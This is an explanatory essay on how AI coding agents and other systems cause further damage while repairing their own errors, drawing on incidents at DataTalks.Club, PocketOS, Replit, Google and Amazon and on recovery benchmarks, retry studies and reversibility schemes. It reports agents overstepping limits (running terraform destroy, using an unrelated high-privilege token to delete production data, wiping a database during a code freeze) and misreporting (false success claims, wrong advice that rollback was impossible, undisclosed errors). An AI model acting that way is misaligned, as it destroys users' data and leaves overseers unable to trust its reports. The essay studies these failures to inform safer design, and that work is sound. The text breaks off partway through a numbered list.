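On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. By about 11 pm, the agent had deleted the separate platform that hosts his DataTalks.Club courses. Grigorev describes the sequence in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

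Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, which links each item in the description to an actual server, network or database. It compares the description with the state file to work out what to create, change or delete. Without the state file, Terraform starts building everything again. Its "destroy" command removes whatever the state file lists.

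The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, and he had forgotten to copy it to his new one. The deletion followed in six steps:

1. The agent ran Terraform without the state file, and Terraform began to build a second copy of infrastructure that already existed.
2. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
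3. He told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those. It began removing them with AWS's own command-line tool.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including the old state file, from his old computer so that the agent could compare the new resources with it.
5. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
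6. The agent reported that it could not finish the clean-up as it had been doing and would run "terraform destroy" instead. Terraform deleted everything on the old list.

The initial failure did little harm. The course platform was still working, and running the duplicates overnight would probably have added little to the bill. The clean-up deleted the network, the load balancers and a database holding two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with its automatic backups. The platform was down for about 24 hours, until AWS staff restored the database from a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account. Nearly all of this was secondary harm, since either leaving the duplicates alone or continuing to delete them one at a time would have avoided it.

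Before changing its method, the agent explained that removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created them. Grigorev found this logical at the time, but Terraform had also created the live platform, so the same argument applied to the resources he wanted to keep. Only the state file distinguished the duplicates from the live platform. The file that Terraform wrote during the interrupted run should have listed only the duplicates, so the same command would probably have been safe before step 5.

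The new method also put much more at risk, because a mistaken "destroy" deletes the whole list of items, whereas a mistake in deleting them one by one removes only one. Terraform normally displays that list and waits for someone to type "yes", but in his timeline Grigorev refers to an auto-approved command, which skips the confirmation.

The deletion happened because the missing state file, which was outdated, was restored before the "destroy" command ran (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1424*). Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake explains the duplicates, not the deletion.

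Grigorev blames himself for the incident, and he was responsible for much of it. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He let the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing the plans himself, and he gave it the old state file in the middle of a clean-up. He had also never fully tested restoring his backups. Claude Code can be set to ask before taking particular actions, but Nolan reports that some programmers let it do more by itself to save time.

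Grigorev is a little generous to the agent. It replaced the file that determined what the "destroy" command would delete, then ran the command, apparently without checking what the file listed. Checking would have taken the agent very little time, though a tired engineer could make the same mistake. When Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent told him plainly that the database was gone. He now reviews every plan and runs all destructive commands himself.

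### Four other incidents

Similar sequences have occurred with other companies' agents, although the evidence for them is thinner.

| Agent | Initial failure | Attempted repair | False assumption | Accuracy of the agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at DataTalks.Club | Terraform created duplicates | Destroy everything in the state file | The file listed only the duplicates | Accurate when the owner asked |
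| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Empty results from database queries, by the agent's account | A command that wiped the live database | Unclear, though it also wrongly ruled out a rollback | Right about the deletion, wrong about recovery |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | A command to create a folder failed | Moving the files back | The folder existed and contained the files | Reported success at first, admitted the loss later |
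| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | An unspecified problem | Deleting and recreating an environment, according to anonymous employees | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cursor, at PocketOS, April 2026 | A credential mismatch | Deleting a storage volume | The deletion would affect only the test system, by the agent's account | Accurate about its actions, as far as outsiders can check |

The closest parallel to DataTalks.Club is PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, working in the staging environment, a separate system for testing changes. The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

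The agent had no obvious way to do this, so it looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it had full permissions, including the power to delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the company's production database and its recent backups. The next day, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware.

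If the agent had stopped and asked about the mismatch, it would mainly have delayed a routine task. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway for building a system where one request could delete a volume without confirmation. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, also faults PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure. But Crane says the agent was given a task in staging and reached the live system only through the token. He says he didn't know how powerful the token was and would never have stored it if he had.

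The Kiro incident is the most disputed. The Financial Times, citing anonymous Amazon employees, reported that the company's coding agent ran into a problem while working autonomously and decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* repeats this account and reports a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected one service, which shows customers their costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

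Both accounts could be true. A misconfigured role would explain how Kiro could delete the environment, while the employees' account is about why it tried. Amazon is right that any tool or person with the same access could have caused the same outage. But the company did not describe what Kiro had done, so outsiders can't tell what the original problem was or whether a milder repair would have worked.

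The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune reports that it later described itself as "panicking in response to empty queries", and that it told Lemkin a rollback, which restores a saved earlier state, would not work. He recovered the data anyway, but the loss could have become permanent if he had believed the agent's wrong advice.

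Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files.

Vanlightly adds in *Remediation* that the agent then listed the contents of the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete. The check was useless because the folder would look empty whether the files had moved or disappeared. Listing the contents of the new folder would have exposed the problem. When Gupta asked the agent to reverse the move, it tried to retrieve files from a place that had never existed.

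Vanlightly concludes that agents may be poor at repairing their own mistakes because the misunderstanding that caused the mistake also spoils the repair. Gupta's case fits this well. But an agent can check the actual files again before it acts, as Gemini CLI could have done after the first failed command, so the argument counts more against repairing from memory than against letting agents attempt repairs at all.

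Only the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases clearly involve secondary harm. The Kiro outage probably does too, if the anonymous employees are right. Gupta's files were gone before the attempted repair began, and the failed repair caused no known further loss. The Replit deletion counts as secondary harm only if the agent was responding to empty queries, and the only evidence for that is the agent's own explanation.

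### Why a confession is weak evidence

The agents from Replit, Google and Cursor all produced dramatic apologies. Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Gemini CLI wrote of its "gross incompetence", as quoted on Slashdot. Crane published the Cursor agent's full statement, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

A language model writes a statement like this after the event, when a user, often an angry one, asks why the agent acted as it did. The model can usually list what it did and which rules it broke, because the conversation contains the agent's instructions, the commands and their results. The conversation does not record the internal process that selected a command. A confession is a natural reply to an angry user, whether or not it describes the cause.

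Parts of the PocketOS confession can be checked. Railway's own post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), reproduces the deletion request, and Crane says that the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own. The agent also wrote that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only the staging system. The outcome can't confirm this, because the agent would have sent the same request if it had never considered which systems used the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* sensibly advises readers to be skeptical of such details.

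Clearer labels on the volumes might have helped if the agent had considered the question and guessed wrongly. But if it had not considered the question, it would have had no reason to read them, and blocking the deletion would have been a better safeguard.

Replit's agent was wrong about a plain matter of fact, which is a further reason to be careful with its statements. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* said that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost, and both statements proved false. The agent's claim of "panic" deserves even less weight, because people often use that word to excuse hasty acts in the text from which models learn.

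What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of its reasons than what it writes afterward. The DataTalks.Club agent explained why it would use "destroy" before running the command, so the explanation was at least part of the text that led to the command. It may still have left out the deciding factor. A more reliable method is to restore the system to its state just before the command, change one detail, such as adding a note that the volume is shared, and rerun the agent many times to see whether its choice changes.

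Like the aircraft accident reports, these accounts are also one-sided, since nobody writes a post about an agent that quietly reversed a wrong setting.

### Restarting agents just after a mistake

In November, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology published *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark that repeatedly restores agents to the same point. They saved the state of simulated systems immediately after an agent had made an error, then had other models take over from there.

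Nobody planted the errors. Ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, made 4,568 attempts at 487 tasks in three existing test environments. In τ²-bench, an agent serves a simulated telecom or bank customer. In BFCL, it carries out a script of requests, and in AppWorld, it works across a person's apps, for example to make payments.

Earlier benchmarks mostly inserted faults that are easy to notice, such as a function that stops working. An agent's own errors, however, often look like success. For example, if the agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system still reports that roaming is on.

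Dokme and colleagues used software to flag changes that departed from each task's reference solution, which produced 1,886 candidate errors. They selected 129 by a fixed procedure that took no account of how well any model later recovered. Each became a checkpoint, consisting of the state of the environment and the conversation up to that point. Twelve models resumed from the checkpoints with four levels of help:

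- **Unaided:** the model simply continues the conversation.
- **Notice:** one added sentence states that an earlier action was a mistake.
- **Location:** the note also identifies the action.
- **Repair guidance:** the model also receives an explanation of what went wrong, a tested way to undo it where one exists, and advice on when to involve the user.

The ten open-weight models ran all 129 checkpoints. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, ran only the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL. Each model ran its checkpoints at four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 runs.

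### Correction, recovery and disclosure

The benchmark separately scores several ways an agent can partly deal with an error. Suppose a customer asks an agent to turn on roaming for her phone, and it turns on roaming for her tablet instead. Correction means roaming on the tablet is off again by the end of the run. Disclosure means the agent has told her about the mistake, whether before or after fixing it. The agent can do either without the other, and it can do both and still leave roaming off on her phone.

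Complete recovery requires the agent to correct the error, finish the original task and leave other protected records intact. When a customer is involved, the agent must also disclose the error, meet the customer's request, follow company policy and make no false claims about what it has done.

An agent can finish its task and still leave damage that the usual test of success overlooks. In AppWorld, 84 runs passed the original test and would have counted as successes on an ordinary benchmark, but 40 of them left the error in place. In some of those, a duplicate payment remained.

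GPT-6.1-sol recovered most often, as the pooled results show.

| Help | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair guidance | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Telling most models that they had made a mistake, or even which action was the mistake, made almost no difference. This is surprising, since the conversation already contained the action and the request it failed to meet. The models seem to have needed an explicit statement of the consequence, for example that roaming was now on for the wrong line and could be switched off.

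Guidance helped models correct their errors more than it helped them recover completely. With guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the 38 errors in τ²-bench but never recovered completely, because in all ten runs the customer still did not get what she had asked for. On 18 BFCL checkpoints, Dokme and colleagues gave ten models the exact commands for the repair. The correction rate rose by another 14 percentage points, but the complete recovery rate rose by only about three, which could be chance. Part of the difficulty is therefore returning to the task after the repair.

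### Errors that nobody could fix

The headline rates include errors with no known fix, which makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether each error could be fixed. They fixed 57 errors, proved that 15 could not be fixed, and were unable to determine whether the other 57 could be.

On the 37 fixable errors in τ²-bench and BFCL, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54 percent of recoveries with guidance and about 32 percent without it. Nine of the 12 models corrected none of these errors without guidance. Of the 57 errors across all three environments that had a working fix, 12 were not corrected by any model in any run.

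The proofs of impossibility use a strict standard, which requires the agent to restore the original state. In one BFCL task, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it ordered a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading system can cancel an order but cannot erase it, so no agent could return the order book to its original state. A cancelled order and an apology would be reasonable compensation and would presumably satisfy a real customer, but the benchmark would count them as a failure to correct the error.

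In other cases the strict standard matches common sense, because some actions make a fix impossible as soon as the agent takes them. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 of the BFCL attempts step by step. In nine, a fix was possible just before the erroneous action but not just after it. In 14, a fix was still possible at the end, and for the remaining seven they could not tell.

### What the models did instead

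Most models continued the task without ever mentioning the error. On the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the mistake in 74 percent of its runs without guidance. No other model did so in more than 6 percent, even when it had just been told of the mistake in a note.

Guidance that included a reminder to explain the error made disclosure common, but agents often disclosed an error without fixing it. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61 percent of its runs and corrected it in none. A customer who learned that her tablet was on the wrong plan could at least ask for help, but she would still have to call someone else to change it.

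In 13 of the guided BFCL runs where the agent corrected the error, or about 15 percent, it later undid the correction. Ten of the 13 runs came from open-weight models, and in all ten the reversal followed something the agent did without being asked. Even when the benchmark's own software repaired the error and added the repair to the conversation, the agent undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A check made immediately after a repair would miss these reversals.

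The results include little evidence of secondary harm, partly because the benchmark was not built to measure it. The closest figure is from AppWorld, where four of the 25 guided runs that corrected the error also damaged records the agent was supposed to leave alone. The numbers are small, and the damage could have come from either the repair or later work on the task. In 26 percent of its τ²-bench runs, gpt-oss-20b left the error uncorrected and made another change to the affected phone line or account, such as buying data for the wrong line. Dokme and colleagues did not judge whether each of those changes was itself a mistake.

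The benchmark's agents mostly did too little about their errors, while the agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS did far too much. This may be because some errors were more visible than others. An agent has to deal with a credential mismatch to continue its task, but it can continue with roaming on the wrong line. If agents mainly repair whatever keeps them from finishing a task, they will tend to ignore damage that doesn't and take drastic steps against obstacles. The five incidents and one benchmark are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it with both kinds of error in the same systems.

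### Should the agent ask first?

Dokme and colleagues allow an agent to fix an error before telling the customer, reasoning that the repair only restores the customer's own records and that asking first takes longer. When GPT-6.1-sol had the location of the error, it usually made the repair first. With guidance to ask first, its complete recoveries in τ²-bench took a median of 15 model calls, compared with 11 without guidance.

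Recovery scores depend heavily on whether the agent must explain the error and obtain agreement before correcting it. In a supporting study with three runs per checkpoint, GPT-6.1-sol completed 32 of 54 recoveries in τ²-bench when it knew the error's location, but only two of those 32 would count under this stricter rule. With guidance, 43 of its 44 completed recoveries would still count.

Acting first is reasonable for a roaming setting, which the agent can quickly switch back if it has misunderstood. It would be a bad general habit, because the agent at PocketOS also acted first and explained itself afterwards. The benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent can tell these situations apart, so one that always fixes small errors without asking could score well and still delete a storage volume.

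### How far the results carry over

The ten open-weight models made all the original errors, so GPT-6.1-sol never had to deal with one of its own. The comparison is fair because every model faces the same error in the same state, but most of the runs test how well a model repairs another model's error. If Vanlightly is right that a misunderstanding persists into the repair, this should be easier than repairing an error that arose from the model's own misunderstanding, and the results may be too favourable. On the other hand, a strong model might make fewer errors of this sort in the first place, and might leave itself a clearer record of what it was trying to do.

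The settings probably hurt the models' performance. The GPT-6.1-sol runs used low reasoning effort, and the Qwen3 models ran with extended reasoning switched off. More reasoning seems likely to help a model notice an old mistake in a long conversation. The open-weight models also include several small ones, which lower the average for all 12.

Models are improving so quickly that any particular rate will soon be out of date. In the supporting study, GPT-5.5, working unaided on the fixable τ²-bench errors, finished the original task in 36 of 54 runs but corrected none of the errors. GPT-6.1-sol, a later model from the same company, corrected 27 and made 20 complete recoveries. With guidance, GPT-5.5 made 21 complete recoveries and GPT-6.1-sol made 44. The gap between finishing a task and repairing the damage was much smaller for the later model, at least on these problems.

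The fixable errors tend to affect only a single field or record, however. All 18 fixable checkpoints in τ²-bench come from 14 telecom tasks, and 17 of them involve an action on the wrong line, account or similar item. Grigorev's agent had to separate two sets of nearly identical cloud resources while the inventory was changing, which is a much harder problem than switching off roaming.

In τ²-bench, another language model also judged whether an agent had disclosed the error and whether the customer got what she wanted. Two of the researchers independently checked ten cases and agreed with all 60 of the judge's answers, but ten cases is a small sample. People individually reviewed only 27 of the 129 errors, and only the software screen and an AI scan checked the rest, so a few may have been acceptable actions that a model was right to leave alone.

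## How retrying and undoing can add damage

AI agents repair their errors in much the same ways that ordinary software has for decades. A retry sends a request again after it fails or goes unanswered. A rollback restores a system to a saved earlier state. Compensation is a new action, such as refunding a payment, that offsets an effect nobody can erase.

These operations usually help, but each depends on an assumption. Retrying means assuming that the service has room for another request and has not already carried out the last one. Rolling back means assuming that nothing worth keeping has happened since the save. Compensating means assuming that the unwanted effect occurred and that something can make up for it.

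### Retries that keep a service overloaded

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. After a brief fault, every client retries three times. Each original request now produces four attempts, so 2,800 arrive every second, almost three times what the service can handle.

Whether the service recovers depends on how many of its answers are useful, meaning that a client is still waiting for them. If all 1,000 answers a second are useful, 1,000 clients stop retrying each second while 700 new ones arrive, so the number waiting falls by 300 a second. A ten-second fault would leave 7,000 clients waiting, and the service would catch up in about 23 seconds.

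But an overloaded service also builds up a queue. When the queue is long enough, clients stop waiting and send another copy of each request before the first reaches the front. The service is as busy as before, but many of its answers are no longer useful. If only a quarter are useful, it serves 250 clients a second and fails the other 450, whose retries keep it overloaded after the fault has gone.

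| Useful share of the work | Clients served each second | Change in unserved clients each second |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | −300 |
| 70% | 700 | 0 |
| 25% | 250 | +450 |

Engineers call an overload that outlasts its cause a metastable failure. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated one on a server that could handle an average of ten requests a second and normally received 9.5. Clients waited nine seconds for an answer before retrying, up to three times. The load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned to normal. Ten minutes later the queue was still full, and the server was doing almost no useful work.

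The tipping point is a queue of roughly 90 requests. A new request then waits about nine seconds, which is the time limit, so most requests time out once the queue grows longer. Without retries, the server would gradually clear its queue, because it handles slightly more requests than it receives. The lasting overload is therefore secondary harm from the retries. In the simulation, limiting arrivals to eight a second brought the server back quickly but meant turning some clients away.

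Clients may be able to avoid this damage without giving up retries. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that gets stuck because it uses capacity on retries of requests it has already served. The failure disappears if clients wait longer and longer between attempts (exponential backoff). Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer having the server handle original requests before retries, which avoids the extra delay.

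*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, in which retries helped to sustain more than half of the overloads. The study also classed at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade as metastable. Like the accident reports, these figures leave out the retries that worked.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an automated clean-up deleted an old list of network addresses that another program had just put back into use, which left the database's address record empty. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 am the next day, after more than two and a half hours, but customers could not start new virtual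 machines normally until 1:50 pm.

Retries caused part of the delay. AWS runs virtual machines on physical servers, and a management program has to keep renewing a temporary lease on each server. The renewals depend on the DynamoDB database, so leases had been expiring during the outage. When the database came back, the program began to re-establish leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the program queued more work to try again. AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse".

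AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the management program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am, 74 minutes later, the program had leases on every server. If a controlled renewal had started at 2:25 am and also taken 74 minutes, it would have finished at about 3:40 am, so the retries added nearly two hours by this rough estimate. Virtual machines already running were unaffected.

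Another recovery action took working equipment out of service later that morning. Load balancers spread traffic across many machines, and AWS automatically withdraws any that fail a health check. Network settings were slow to reach newly started machines, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. Machines dropped out, then came back when they passed the next check. This put more load on the checking system, which delayed checks and triggered an automatic failover that withdrew more capacity.

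At 9:36 am, engineers switched off the failover, which resolved the connection errors. This is unusually direct evidence of secondary harm, because the engineers stopped the recovery action and could observe the result. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can withdraw during a failover, much as Airbus limited elevator movement.

### When a payment may have gone through

A single retry can also do harm if the original request succeeded. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay an invoice and the request times out. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle this problem, distinguishes three possibilities: the payment failed before it started, it is still in progress, or it finished without the agent being able to see it. Sending the request again completes the task in the first case and pays the invoice twice in the others.

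An agent can often avoid the duplicate by checking the account before it retries, but it may not check consistently. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave agents an error message that did not reveal whether an action had taken effect. In one pair of runs, the same model checked first in one run and retried without checking in the other. This kind of error alone caused the weaker models to fail 34 percent of the tasks they had otherwise passed.

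In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured when checking before a retry prevents duplicates. Nine models carried out jobs such as billing customers and publishing announcements on simulated services, which sometimes lost replies or delayed requests. When the action had finished and only the reply was missing, the strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5 percent of runs, compared with 18 percent for weaker models. But when the original request was still on its way, the strongest models created a duplicate in 56 percent of runs. They checked, found nothing and tried again, and then both requests went through.

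Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within T seconds when the original request is lost, which means it must resend the request within that time. If the original is only delayed, by more than T plus the time records take to update, then until it arrives the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. The agent therefore sends another, and the original arrives later.

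If the limit is known, the agent can wait until it has passed and then check, but few services publish one. When delays in the tests varied widely, even an hour of waiting prevented fewer duplicates than a simpler remedy, the idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request and reuses on every retry. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat, so a retry is safe even if the first request is still on its way.

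When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98 percent of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. In every run that still had duplicates, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried.

An agent can easily change a key by accident. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the content of the request and the time period in which the agent sends it. But Wang, Wen and colleagues warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that a retry may not match the original key, because a language model writes each request from scratch. An agent that rewords a payment reference, or retries just after one period ends, could pay twice. It seems safer for the software around the agent to create the key once and keep it. With such software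 and keys on every action, 99 percent of Li's runs completed each action exactly once.

The service also has to require a key, so that it can recognize a repeated request. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a gap in ACP, a protocol that agents can use to make purchases. ACP's ordinary web interface requires a key when an agent completes a checkout, but its version for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes the key optional. A repeated request without a key could produce a second payment and a second order.

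Scripted retries can create duplicate actions before the agent detects a failure. When Li added software that automatically resent failed requests, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

Refusing to retry is also risky because the invoice may go unpaid. *RetryBench* therefore records both whether the agent had good grounds to retry and whether the job got done. Blind retries get no credit for caution, even when they happen to avoid a duplicate, and an agent that never retries isn't credited with finishing the job.

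### Refunds and other compensation

The usual remedy for a double charge is a refund, but somebody has to notice the error first, and in 90 percent of the runs with duplicates, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged. The extra charge could have emptied an account or caused another payment to bounce before the refund arrived.

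Compensation can also cause harm if the agent is mistaken about what happened. An agent that wrongly believes it charged a customer twice may refund the only valid payment. If there are two charges, it may refund the wrong one, which matters when the order is linked to a particular charge. If a refund request times out, retrying it without checking whether the first attempt succeeded may refund the customer twice, unless the service recognises the repeat.

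Some effects are much harder to make up for than the mistaken stock order in SecondChance. If an agent emails a customer's medical history to the wrong person, an apology does little, because the recipient still knows what the email contained.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback avoids some of these difficulties by restoring the earlier state directly, but it restores only what the system saved. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe to Resume?* that an agent can resume with some parts restored and its memory or the outside world left unchanged by the rollback, a combination that never existed before.

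For example, an agent corrects a price list, records in its notes that the job is finished, and emails the new prices to customers. An engineer then restores the previous day's files to fix an unrelated mistake. The list now has the old prices, but the job is still marked as finished in the agent's notes and the customers still have the email. If the engineer restores the notes as well, the agent may correct the list again and send everyone a second email.

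Restoring an agent's own state may not remove the original error. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace where each error began in the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again after going back.

Errors also tended to occur early in a run but become visible much later. The median gap between an error and its visible result was 67 percent of the run, so a rollback would often have discarded most of the work. The language model's annotations involve judgement, and these teams were mainly answering research questions rather than operating live systems. Still, the findings suggest that before an agent resumes, it needs to learn what went wrong as well as recover its old files.

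### Five classes of reversibility

If undoing is unreliable, an agent should ideally determine before it acts whether it could reverse the result. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 17 November 2026) proposes five classes for the actions that agents take through their tools.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a database | Act freely |
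| R1, restorable | Writing back a complete record of the earlier state | Saving a version of a project in Git, a version-control program | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
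| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action falls into R1 only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The record must also survive the action, unlike the automatic backups that disappeared with the DataTalks.Club database. Creating a table falls into R2 because deleting it can leave a small trace elsewhere in the database.

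Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, they provisionally labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable (R1). Even 31 may be too many, because Sufi moved 30 of them to less reversible classes when he reviewed them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. One author's review cannot settle which labels are right, but mistakes about R1 matter most because it is the only class in which an agent may change things without permission or a budget.

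A simple undo can fail even when the earlier state is available. In each of eight tests, someone edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the agent's saved copy erased the later edit. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's. When both edits affected the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

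An undo can also remove the wrong change. Git has a command that steps a project back by one saved version. In one test, a colleague had saved a version on top of the agent's, so the command removed the colleague's version from the project history and left the agent's in place. In another test, the agent saved its work while Git was partway through merging two sets of changes. Undoing the save restored the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished merge.

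Whether an undo works can depend on the program as well as the action. Reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. All three browsers lost a draft written in an editor that allows formatting. A label such as "closing a tab is hard to recover" is therefore only a rough guide, and a developer who wants to rely on an undo has to test it where the agent will work.

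The classes also leave out how serious an action is. A large mistaken payment may be compensable and still ruin a small business before the money comes back, while a harmless public comment is irreversible. An approval policy needs to consider both how serious an action is and whether it can be reversed.

### STRATUS and the no-worse rule

Another approach is to let an agent attempt a repair, measure the result and undo anything that makes matters worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of AI agents that does this for faults in cloud services. STRATUS gives the state of a service a severity score:

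μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃C

Here A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, C is lost capacity, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair then follows four steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
2. An agent carries out a repair of at most 20 commands, while the other agents in STRATUS may not change anything.
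3. STRATUS measures the severity again.
4. It keeps the repair if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes the commands in reverse order.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, severity rises from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the original state. If every undo works perfectly, no completed attempt can leave severity above its starting value, however many attempts the agents make.

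STRATUS allows only actions that have a matching undo. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it, and it blocks the deletion of a whole section of the system. Where it can, it also tests a command without applying it.

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud faults.

| Version | AIOpsLab: solved out of 13 | ITBench: solved out of 18 |
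|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 2 |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 | 9 |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 | 9 |

On AIOpsLab, undo accounted for most of the improvement. Failed repairs had left the system harder to fix, so further attempts achieved little unless STRATUS first undid the damage. On ITBench, undo did not help STRATUS solve any more problems. In eight ITBench problems, restarting the failing parts was enough to remove the simulated fault, so the agents had less need for riskier repairs. Chen and colleagues caution that a restart may not fix a lasting fault in a real system, and that without undo, side effects too small to trigger an alert could build up.

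All three versions used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison between versions is more useful, although it covers only 31 problems. A stronger model would probably need fewer attempts and benefit less often from undo.

The no-worse rule permits some secondary harm even when it works as intended. Customers still experience the period when severity is 30, even if the original state is later restored. The 20-command limit restricts the length of a repair but not how bad the service can get during the repair. The score can also miss damage. A repair that deletes old customer records might trigger no alert and leave capacity unchanged, in which case STRATUS would keep it.

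The rule also compares the system with its state before the repair, rather than with how it would have fared without the repair. A repair that leaves the severity unchanged therefore passes, even if the service was about to recover by itself and the repair prolonged the outage. STRATUS might also undo a repair that had slowed a rapid decline, because the service still got worse. Comparing the service with an unrepaired copy would be better, but a live system seldom has one.

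The guarantee fails when an effect cannot be undone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command. If a repair restarts an ordering service that then sends thousands of delayed emails, STRATUS can restore the service's settings but cannot recall the emails. The method also assumes that no other agent is making changes. If an engineer adjusts the same settings during a repair, the undo could erase that work, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

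Blocking every action that has no undo would protect the guarantee, but it would also prevent some necessary repairs. Revoking a leaked password counts as hard to recover in Waghmare and Sufi's classification, because someone may have to restore access for everyone who relied on it. But leaving the password active until a person is available could do much more damage.

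## Is behaviour after an error neglected?

Tested undo steps, request keys and limits on repairs all take engineering time that a developer could instead spend on preventing the first error. The argument for spending more of that time on what happens afterwards has four premises:

1. A substantial share of severe harm comes from the response to a failure.
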